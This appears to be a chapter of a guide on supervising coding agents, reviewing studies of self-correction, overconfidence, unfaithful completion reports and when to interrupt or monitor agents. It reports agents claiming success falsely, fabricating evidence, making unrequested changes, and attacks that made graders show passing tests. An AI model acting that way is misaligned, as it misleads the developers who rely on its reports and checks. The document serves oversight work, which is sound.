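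When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5's thoughts, the rejection rate rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%, so repetition doesn't explain the effect. A general warning that the model's previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3.3%.

The role label is also only part of the explanation. Putting plain brackets around the copied claim raised Qwen2.5's rate to 33.3%, so setting the claim apart from the surrounding text helped. The word "memory" helped too, since the memory note reached 70.0% while a system note with the same role but a nonsense tag reached only 30.0%.

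Explicitly rejecting a false claim is also different from getting the answer right. With the claim left in its thoughts, Qwen2.5 rejected it in 16.7% of cases but gave the right final answer in 76.7%. It had recalculated the value without mentioning the mistake. Under the same condition, Llama never rejected the claim but was right 70.0% of the time. With the memory note, Llama rejected 86.7% of the claims but was right only 56.7% of the time. The drop from 70.0% could be chance, but the relabelling clearly made errors more visible without measurably improving the answers.

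Stating a correction openly is still useful in a long task. If the billing agent silently calculates one balance correctly but its earlier statement that refunds are negative stays in the context, a later step may rely on that statement. In a separate test with a neutral prompt, Qwen2.5 adopted a wrong claim from its own thoughts in about 83% of cases, compared with at most 3.3% when the claim came from outside. Silent recalculation may therefore have depended on the request to audit.

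Models sometimes accept wrong claims from outside, though. One sentence telling Qwen2.5 to treat the memory note as true and not verify it raised the adoption rate from 3.3% to 70%. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a simulated user insisted on a claim that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along with the claim in all six replies without mentioning the contradiction, which Claude Code never did.

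### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

In Li's experiment on school mathematics, the strongest model seemed to be the worst at correcting itself. DeepSeek solved 94.0% of the problems but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku solved 66.4% and 70.4% of the problems, and each corrected more than a quarter of its errors.

Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. A shallow error is a slip in carrying out a sound plan, such as a wrong multiplication, and checking the steps often reveals it. A deep error is in the plan itself or the reading of the problem, so each later step can look correct. In the billing example, a mistyped column name would be shallow, and the belief that refunds are negative would be deep.

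The types of error partly fit this proposal. Calculation mistakes were 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and the rest of DeepSeek's were errors of logic or interpretation. In up to three rounds of review, GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its errors and DeepSeek corrected 20.0%.

But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors. DeepSeek's reported shares of 44%, 33% and 22% can't come from 30 errors, so the classification apparently covered only some of them. Claude 3 Haiku doesn't fit the pattern either, because it had far fewer calculation mistakes than GPT-3.5 (37%) but a slightly higher correction rate.

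Selection may be a simpler explanation. A model that solves 94% of the problems fails only on the ones that are hardest for it, and those are still hard on a second attempt, which would lower its correction rate whatever kind of mistake it made. The idea of deep errors is not an established rule about stronger models, but it is still useful to a supervisor, because rereading the code is unlikely to expose a wrong assumption that both the code and its tests share.

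### Weighing the explanations

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. People who write example answers for a model usually write polished ones that don't show a mistake being corrected. In the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets that reasoning models generated, the median examples contained 30 and 170 of these words, although those texts are also much longer.

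To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and the model's blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the school mathematics problems, it recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own replies, up from 1.9%. The training clearly helped, but by less than the 76.0% reduction implies, because the blind spot is calculated from the ratio of the two recovery rates, and recovery from users' errors on these problems fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. If that rate had stayed the same, the remaining blind spot on these problems would have been 44% instead of 35%.

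A related explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that training teaches a model to respond to claims from users and tools, but not to single out and reject a sentence in its own thoughts. Tsui found some support for this inside two small models. Shifting Llama's internal state towards the one it has when reading a user's text raised its recovery rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the state in that direction, so the word must work in some other way.

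Both explanations assume that the model has the knowledge it needs, which is often true of planted errors but less often of natural ones. Tsui also collected errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or they may have had it and still failed to use it.

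The 64.5% blind spot therefore doesn't measure how many of a model's real mistakes it could correct if they came from someone else. The small models' results suggest that missing knowledge or information is the larger problem for natural errors, although bigger models may do better.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to the reasoning models of 2026. The reasoning models in both experiments date from 2025, and most had little to gain from a changed label. DeepSeek-R1 rejected every wrong claim in every condition of a small test. Qwen3 30B still gained 30 points from the memory note, so reasoning doesn't always remove the effect. Tsui's test is hard to repeat on most commercial models because experimenters can't write the beginning of the model's reply.

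Neither experiment involved code, where a model's own text is less clearly separate from outside text. When an agent reopens a file it wrote, the harness returns the contents as tool output. If the label mattered most, rereading the file should help the agent find its errors. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but studies of whole coding tasks show that models can be overconfident even about code presented as another agent's work.

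### Estimating success before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked models to estimate the chance that a coding agent built on the same model would succeed. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real projects, in which a typical solution altered about 107 lines across four files.

Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the task and the project but couldn't run or change anything. During the work, it saw a quarter, half and then three quarters of the trajectory. Afterwards, it read the finished patch. In the ordinary review, it just estimated whether the patch was correct, while in the adversarial review, it first had to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps.

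| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, adversarial review | 61% | 62% | 47% |

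Almost every average estimate was too high. Gemini's ordinary reviews predicted success 77% of the time, but only 22% of its patches worked. Claude's estimates fell below its actual success rate late in the work, but it had not noticed which runs were failing, since its confidence fell on successful and failed runs alike. For all three models, the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within about five points of each other.

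A useful estimate should be higher for good patches than for bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a model rated a random successful patch above a random failed one, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary reviews scored 58% for GPT, 51% for Gemini and 55% for Claude. Estimates made before any code existed scored higher for all three models, at 62%, 53% and 64%, but the differences were within the margin of error.

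Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task difficult. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted that anyone could find the exact name of an internal setting without documentation. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after reading a tidy patch that used a plausible name, but the patch failed.

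Asking reviewers to look for bugs produced the estimates that best matched the results. Another failed patch, from a different task, added a book identifier to the list of fields that a search program retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer gave it 25%, after noticing that another function would still leave the identifier out of the results.

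For GPT, however, the adversarial prompt mostly lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones, so they were no better for distinguishing between the two. A developer could get the same benefit by adjusting the ordinary estimates to match past results. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, but there were so few successful patches that these differences could be due to chance.

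By a rough calculation, a developer who accepted every patch rated at 70% or more would accept more wrong patches than correct ones. The three models succeeded on 28% of tasks on average. Ordinary reviews rated 72% of the failed patches at 70% or more, and adversarial reviews 45%. Of 100 patches, the developer would accept about 52 wrong ones after ordinary reviews and 32 after adversarial ones. Even if all 28 correct patches were accepted too, only 35% of the accepted patches would be correct after ordinary reviews and 46% after adversarial ones.

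The estimating agents could not run any code, so an agent with a good test suite may judge its work better. Stronger models have also since replaced the three tested. But the reviewers were still far too confident when they read each patch in a fresh session, as another agent's work, so moving code out of the conversation that produced it is not enough to prevent overconfidence.

### Judging their own code and another model's

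If models favoured their own code, a developer could fix much of the problem by having another company's model review it. Kaddour and colleagues compared GPT's and Gemini's ratings of both models' patches, using 25 patches in each comparison.

| Reviewer | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

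GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. This may reflect better code rather than favouritism, since GPT's patches succeeded more often across the full set of 100 tasks (35% compared with 22%). All four average ratings were well above those success rates, and neither model distinguished good patches from bad ones much better than chance.

This small comparison seems to be the only direct evidence on the question in the studies discussed here. Tsui's mathematics results are weak evidence that a different model could help. The 14 models corrected 62% of other language models' errors, while three small models corrected about a tenth or less of their own. But the two tests used models and problems too different to attribute the gap to whose errors were being corrected.

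Agreement between models is weak evidence too. When Kaddour and colleagues' three models predicted outcomes before the work began, all three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the adversarial prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. A second reviewer adds little to the first if the same surface features lead both to approve the work.

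### Business errors that raise no exception

The feedback an agent receives as it works may also contribute to its overconfidence. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave a coding agent tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. The agent wrote and ran scripts to change a fictional company's records, and a separate program then checked the database against the correct result. They tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 scenarios.

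With Claude, the agent scored above 80% on the easy scenarios, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest supplier. It did worse as the number of constraints grew, but it almost always reported success.

In one scenario, company policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The database recorded each vendor's country, but the agent's script searched the vendor's name for words such as "American" or "Northern". The script would accept a Canadian firm called Northern Supplies and reject a Texan firm called Lopez Parts, without raising an error in either case.

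In another scenario, the agent had to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that water-damaged boards were stored in a fridge, searched for a location with that name and found nothing. It concluded that someone had already discarded the boards, but they were in the warehouse with the rest of the stock. The search worked correctly, so again the agent got no error message that might have led it to question its assumption.

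Odoo returns an error for a misspelt field name or a badly formed request, and the agent can then fix its script. It returns no error when an order breaks company policy or costs more than necessary. The agent therefore gets plenty of feedback on whether its code runs, but little on whether the business result is right. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on coding tasks makes agents more likely to treat code that runs as a finished job. They didn't test that idea, and they don't say how many false reports there were.

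### How often completion reports are wrong

In Tang and colleagues' data, inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer had pushed back. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured it without relying on complaints. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, they compared 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions with the records of the work. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went further than the records supported. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so this is not the share of reports that described broken software.

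One study examined 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and found that 69.3% overstated the success of the task. In one session, a user reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist before the program needed them. After the user restarted the server and got the same errors, the agent found that its new code skipped every database command because each one began with a comment. Sorting out such a claim took 4.3 further user messages on average and 12.71 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time the user spent reading.

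In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

Other studies found few false reports. In *Low-Cost Assays*, 14 combinations of agent and model worked on small projects, each with a shortcut that made the job look finished. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported success after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) confirmed only 13 over-claims by four coding agents in about 500 steps of work. In the 288 steps where its author could read the commands, the agent had always run the tests before its final message.

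The length of the task probably explains much of the difference. A one-line request in a small project leaves little to overlook, and if the agent finishes the job, its report of success is accurate. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models chains of 5 to 15 requests, each a few hours' work on code the agent had already written. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step in 18.5% of its attempts. When agents failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations. Even with stronger models, completion reports are still unreliable on work of this length.

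Agents' reports of failure seem more trustworthy than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built and improved other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, and an admission of failure can also be wrong, as when Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore his data. Still, a supervisor with limited time should spend most of it checking claims of success.

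### Checking a completion claim

The developer can start by splitting the agent's report into separate claims and asking for evidence for each. "I fixed the refund bug and everything works" contains at least two claims, and the second is too vague to check. The next table gives examples from the billing project.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | The command, its full output and the version of the code | Run the command again on a clean copy |
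| The refund bug is fixed | A test that reproduces the wrong balance | Confirm that it fails on the old code and passes on the new |
| I reviewed all 12 invoice templates | The list of files the agent opened | Compare the trajectory with the project folder |
| Customers now see the right balance | Several accounts before and after the change | Work out the balances by hand from the payments and refunds |

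Evidence that code works has to come from its final version. In four of the six unsupported reports about newly built agents in *AgentSWE*, the agent claimed that the code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. Even a small edit after the last test can cause this, so the developer should check that the test ran after the last change.

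Rerunning the checks is safer than reading the agent's copy of the results. The grading programs in *Multi-step SWE* rebuild the software from its source code and use their own test runner. Zeng and colleagues added such protections after testing attacks on early versions of the graders. In one attack, a file planted in the project made every test appear to pass. In another, a program appeared to run an encryption function 194 times faster because it stored the answers to repeated inputs. A developer can get much of this protection by copying the source code to a clean folder, restoring the original tests and running them there.

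The next step is to bring in a checker that didn't write the code, such as a colleague or a new agent session. The checker should receive the original request, the changes and the project, but not the first agent's summary, which might persuade it that the work is sound. It also shouldn't be told to trust earlier notes, because Qwen2.5 readily accepted false ones when told not to verify them. Using a different model is reasonable if it costs little, but there is little evidence that it helps. Letting the checker run the program is probably more valuable, since Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read code and were badly overconfident.

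The developer should ask this checker to find faults, not to confirm that the patch is correct. The checker should give an input that triggers each fault it reports, so the developer can quickly dismiss false alarms. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, an adversarial review cost $0.52 on average, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one, but even $0.52 is little compared with the cost of a developer's time. A review that finds no faults is weak evidence that the patch is good, because adversarial reviewers still rated many failed patches highly.

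Once the checker has judged the code, it can compare the first agent's report with the trajectory. Specific questions help it do this. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that examines what the agent says it observed, which evidence it cites, how much it claims to have completed and how it explains the result. The detector scored 93.06% on a measure that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms. Given the same records, the same model scored about 13 points lower when asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues drew both the questions and the test reports from SWE-chat, so the detector may do less well on other agents' reports.

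All of these checks can pass even when the agent has solved the wrong problem. A report can be accurate about every command and test while the code selects vendors by name. Before reading the code, the developer should write down the expected results for a few cases that would reveal a misunderstanding. For the vendor policy, two useful cases are a foreign company with "American" in its name and an American company without it. For the billing program, a customer who paid 100 and received a refund of 40 should show net payments of 60, and a second refund of 60 should bring net payments to zero.

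It also helps to ask the agent separately how confident it is in its solution and whether the request left anything undecided. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. At each step, the agent scored its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. If its uncertainty about the request passed a threshold, it asked for clarification. On the household tasks, a combined measure of whether the agent asked when it needed to, and only then, was 73% higher than with a single confidence score.

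Nobody has shown that the gain carries over to coding, but asking the question takes little effort. The billing agent could be highly confident that its code subtracts refunds correctly and still not know whether a refund should appear in the month of the original purchase or the month the shop paid it. Someone at the shop has to decide that before a test can check it.

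## Deciding when to interrupt

A supervisor who checks only the finished work finds an error after the agent has built on it. Stopping the agent earlier avoids some of the work that would have to be redone, but each interruption takes time, and the agent might have corrected itself a few steps later. Baumann and colleagues found that users rarely interrupt an agent while it is working. Whether more interruptions would help depends on how early errors begin, how long they can still be fixed, and how often agents fix them without help.

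### Three moments in a failed run

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how coding agents fail step by step. The agents worked on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs whose tests check only the final result. Seven models, each in three harnesses, produced 1,794 complete runs totaling more than 63,000 steps, and 1,184 of the runs failed.

In each failed run, annotators marked three moments:

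- the decisive error, which in hindsight determined that the run would fail
- the loss of recovery, the point after which the agent never got back on course
- the first visible sign of the error, such as an error message or a failed check.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then checked each failed run and decided the final labels. Half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7, half could no longer recover by about step 12, and half had shown the first visible sign of a problem by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

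In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing Git project. At step 2, it tried to move into the project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it had settled on the wrong folder for the site. No error appeared until step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

### Why the decisive errors happened

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by what triggered them.

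| Trigger | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a sound approach but carried it out badly | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before making a basic check | 3.7% |
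| Other | 0.6% |

In 57.9% of failed runs, the information needed to avoid the error was available, but the agent ignored, forgot or misread it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder and began its command with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. The command failed with a message that `sudo` could not be found, which meant only that the program was missing. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually set up the folder in the wrong place. It had probably had full rights all along, because its new folder belonged to the administrator account.

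A supervisor doesn't need to be a better programmer than the agent to catch such an error. Asking how the agent knows that it lacks permission might be enough.

### What agents do after recovery is lost

Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after recovery was lost. The next table shows what the agents mostly did in their remaining steps.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
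|---|---|---|---|
| Made checks that could no longer change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Fabricated evidence appeared in 26% of failed runs, counting those where it occurred alongside other behaviours. In 84% of those cases it began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover, so a claim of success late in a troubled run is even less reliable than agents' usual overconfident reports.

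Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts lasted 12. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, but did so before recovery was lost in only 37% of failed ones. The definitions exaggerate this contrast, because in many failed runs the first sign came only after recovery was lost.

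### Testing such labels by rerunning the agent

Zhao and colleagues' annotators knew which runs had failed, and hindsight can make an ordinary step look fatal. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested similar labels by experiment. They took 47 failed runs on real software bugs, restored the files and context at many points in each run, and let the agent continue repeatedly from each point. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates

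V(h_t) = P(success | the run up to step t, with the remaining budget).

The drop at step t is V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t). In one run, the agent searched the project at step 6 and turned to the wrong part of the code. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none of 32 did.

Four language models also read the failed runs and labelled the first mistake in each. At 66% of the labelled steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop. It also did not drop at 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator had labelled. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, with no single step accounting for most of the loss.

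These percentages aren't error rates for Zhao and colleagues' labels, which were for a different question and had two human reviewers. Runs also went wrong early in both studies. The largest drop in Shen and colleagues' study came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and step 7 is about a quarter of the way through a 27-step run.

Two studies differ on how long an agent has to recover. Zhao and colleagues found a median of one step between the decisive error and the point where the agent could no longer recover. Shen and colleagues found a median of six steps between the largest drop in the chance of success and the point where they could be confident that chance was below 15%. Continuing a run several times from the same point can reveal opportunities to recover that the agent missed in a single recorded run.

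Both studies measured agents working alone. A supervisor who supplies the missing fact may still be able to fix a run that the agent could not have fixed itself, but may have to replace more work by then.

The step numbers may also not apply to newer models, which could fail later or for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues mostly used models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and no combination of model and harness passed more than 45% of the tasks.

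### A review at step 10

If the developer of the billing program checks the agent's work at step 10, the timing seems good for intervening but the developer will probably see no reason to. Going by the medians, the decisive error happens at step 7 and the chance to recover is lost at step 12, but the visible sign doesn't appear until step 16. At step 10 there will probably be no failed test or error message, only an agent that seems to be making progress.

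To find an error at this stage, the developer has to compare what the agent assumes with what the task requires.

| The agent's assumption | Its evidence | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds are negative numbers | None | A real refund record |
| Only the invoice page shows a balance | One search for "balance" | The request, which also mentions customer emails |
| It may change the sample data | None | The request, which asks only for a fix to the program |

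The refund record settles the first assumption in a minute, which is quicker than reading the agent's code.

The medians don't show that most runs are still recoverable at step 10, however. Here are five invented runs with the same medians.

| Run | Decisive error | Recovery lost | Situation at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 2 | Step 3 | Recovery already lost |
| B | Step 4 | Step 5 | Recovery already lost |
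| C | Step 7 | Step 12 | Recovery still possible |
| D | Step 14 | Step 15 | No decisive error yet |
| E | Step 30 | Step 31 | No decisive error yet |

The median decisive error occurs at step 7, and the median point at which a run can no longer recover is step 12. Although these medians are five steps apart, the median gap within a run is one step, and the review falls between the two points in only one run.

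In the real data, 39.1% of decisive errors left no step for recovery, 43.9% left three or more, and 239 runs stayed recoverable for over ten steps. A developer can't tell from the step number which kind of run they are watching. The same step number can also fall at different stages of the work on different tasks. Shen and colleagues' main agent took 61 steps on average, so step 10 came much earlier in its work.

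### Predicting failure from the run so far

An automated monitor could check more often than a person. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs, half of which ended in failure, and asked whether each run had already reached the point where it could no longer recover. The model always saw the task's name and the steps so far, and in one of two conditions it also saw the main requirements.

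| Cause of failure | Lost runs detected without requirements | Lost runs detected with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 18.2% | 28.8% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Unchecked assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Limited capability | 12% | 30% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |

The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, although that figure would probably be lower for an agent whose runs fail less often than those in this sample. The requirements helped the monitor least with obstacles in the environment, which tend to show in the agent's own behaviour. Even with them, it missed more than 70% of lost runs. It raised the alarm while the agent could still recover in only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures, so it mostly confirmed failures that had already happened.

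Some monitors may look better than they are because they recognise hard tasks rather than failing attempts. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two using 147,002 recorded runs. They measured how often a monitor scored a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task. After 20,000 tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word), a small trained model did this 50% of the time, no better than guessing. By then, most agents in the main dataset had run a test, and about a third had edited code.

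Srinivasan and colleagues then simulated stopping low-scoring runs and restarting them within the same total budget. In 216 of 224 combinations of budget and stopping rule, letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost. Restarts guided by the monitor beat random ones by up to 1.98 percentage points, but almost entirely because the monitor avoided stopping runs on easy tasks. The simulation tested only fresh starts, which discard everything the agent has learned. A short correction that keeps the run going might do better.

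### Errors that agents fix without help

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied the case for waiting before interrupting an agent. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents or used several desktop programs. The researchers identified 1,403 errors, of which the agents resolved 725 (52%) without outside help.

The rate was 54.8% for desktop tasks and 32.8% for web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but some took dozens. In one web task, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem two steps after the wrong click and was back on the airline's site three steps later.

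These rates don't carry over to programming, because a click in the wrong field usually changes the screen at once, while a coding agent can work in the wrong folder for 20 steps without seeing an error. In both settings, though, an error alone isn't enough reason to interrupt, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that most successful coding runs had recovered from one.

How long to wait before interrupting also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors on the desktop tasks, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6%. The gap was similar when Duan and colleagues compared only tasks on which both models had made errors.

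After agents had recovered from one error, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the earlier recovery. The difference could also arise because some types of error are easy to fix every time.

Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. A supervisor who sees an agent fix one mistake should therefore still check for others.

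### Predicting which errors need help

Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, to decide whether an error needs outside help. It receives the task and up to five steps ending with the error, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and any screenshots. Small classifiers, trained on earlier errors and their outcomes, each estimate the risk that the agent won't recover. A language model reads the same steps and gives a yes-or-no prediction.

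ReCoF then combines the estimates, and the language model's answer changes how much each classifier counts. The weight of classifier j is

w_j + (2a − 1)r_j,

where a is 1 if the language model expects no recovery and 0 if it expects one. The weight is therefore w_j + r_j in the first case and w_j − r_j in the second. ReCoF learns both values from past outcomes and sets a separate alarm threshold for each agent model.

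On desktop tasks, ReCoF identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agents did not recover from, depending on the agent's model, while the language model alone identified 44% to 57%. About 70% of ReCoF's alarms were correct. By a rough calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fail to recover from 34 of 100 errors. ReCoF would flag 22 of these and miss 12, and it would raise about 8 unnecessary alarms.

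Duan and colleagues told the predictor where each error occurred, but a supervisor would have to find the error first. They also didn't intervene, so the experiment doesn't show that acting on the predictions would help agents complete more tasks.

The choice between waiting and intervening also depends on the cost of being wrong. Let s be the chance that the agent recovers alone, D the extra cost of leaving an unrepaired error until later, and c the cost of interrupting. If an interruption reliably fixes the error, it is worthwhile when

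(1 − s)D > c.

Suppose an interruption takes 4 minutes and an error left until later takes an extra 10 minutes to fix. If the agent has a 46% chance of recovering on its own, waiting adds an average of 5.4 minutes, so the supervisor should interrupt. If the chance is 66%, waiting adds an average of only 3.4 minutes, so it is better to wait. If the agent's next command could delete a database, the potential damage is so large that the supervisor should interrupt even when recovery is likely.

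### Wink: automatic guidance at Meta

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that intervenes in the work of coding agents at Meta. They identified three kinds of misbehaviour from runs that developers had marked with a "dislike", then used a language model to estimate how common each was in about 43,000 other runs.

| Misbehaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Specification drift: did not follow instructions | 15.95% |
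| Specification drift: made unrequested changes | 6.62% |
| Reasoning problems: repeated actions without progress | 5.21% |
| Tool call failures: repeated invalid calls without correcting them | 14.02% |
| Any of these | 29.2% |

Wink runs in the background while the agent works. At regular intervals, the harness sends a copy of the agent's trajectory to a language model that checks it for misbehaviour. If the model finds any, it writes a correction, which the harness adds to the agent's context after the next action. The developer doesn't see the message. In one session, a developer had asked the agent to use a particular code-review tool, but it began reviewing the files by hand. Wink sent a correction to use the requested tool, and the agent did.

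Checking in the background doesn't delay the agent, but the correction can arrive late. Nanda and colleagues found that some agents had already recovered by then, which made the guidance redundant.

The reported recovery rate was 90.93% for runs with one intervention and 79.07% for runs with several. A language model judged whether the agent had stopped misbehaving and was making progress in the 15 steps after an intervention. It did not judge whether the final code was correct. The rates also include agents that would have recovered without intervention.

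Wink's effect is easier to judge by comparison with runs that received no guidance. In one test, Wink checked for misbehaviour every five steps but sent corrections in only some of the runs. It found misbehaviour in 15.14% of checks in the runs with corrections and 18.61% in those without, a relative reduction of about 19%.

A separate 15-day experiment divided Meta's live traffic in half. With Wink on, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, a relative drop of 4.2%. Agents used 5.3% fewer tokens per session, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. Most sessions had no misbehaviour to correct, which limited how large these changes could be. Still, the benefit is much smaller than a 91% recovery rate suggests. Nobody has tested Wink outside Meta.

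The most common reason agents did not recover was that they ignored the guidance (37%). Others ended the task too soon (22%) or ran into faults in the editor or tools (19%).

### Fixed points, triggers and continuous watching

Reviewing every run at the same step is the easiest rule for a person to follow, but automatically restarting every run at a fixed step can do harm. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting every run at step 10 would lower the average success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 37%, because it would also stop runs that were going well. Restarting only the failed runs, each at its best point, would raise the rate to 57%, but finding that point took hundreds of reruns. A review is less risky than an automatic restart because the developer can let a good run continue.

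Reviewing an agent's work at a particular stage is better than reviewing it after a set number of steps. In 35 of Shen and colleagues' 47 failed runs, the most damaging step came at or before the agent's first edit, and it was usually a search or a file read. Asking the agent to state its assumptions before it edits anything can expose many wrong ideas while little code depends on them.

Triggers start a review when something specific happens. Nanda and colleagues count three or more similar tool calls in a row as a sign of a loop, and a simple program can detect them. An error message that the agent doesn't act on is a better trigger than an error message alone, since successful runs had error signs about as often as failed ones. A long repair could also trigger a review, but the limit has to be generous. A harness that called the developer after five steps would interrupt about half of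 the recoveries that were going to succeed.

Triggers based on predicted failure can save money even when they don't improve results. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that the FailFast–RestartSmart system used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens by stopping unpromising runs, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Most triggers miss errors that don't show in the agent's behaviour, such as a wrong belief about refunds.

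A continuous monitor evaluates every action the agent takes. *Learning When and How to Intervene* compares its own monitor, HiSentinel, with two other methods on 50 software tasks. All three used the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for monitoring, but only HiSentinel's copy was trained for that task.

| Method | Interventions | Judged helpful | Tasks rescued | Tasks spoiled | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
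| No monitor | – | – | – | – | 15 |
| Feedback every five steps | 284 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Every action checked, no training | 24 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Every action checked, HiSentinel | 242 | 109 | 8 | 1 | 22 |

HiSentinel intervened almost as often as the five-step method, but its interventions helped far more often. Frequent checking was not enough, since the untrained monitor also checked every action but rescued only one task. Five-step feedback is not always harmful, since it raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 12 with another coding agent.

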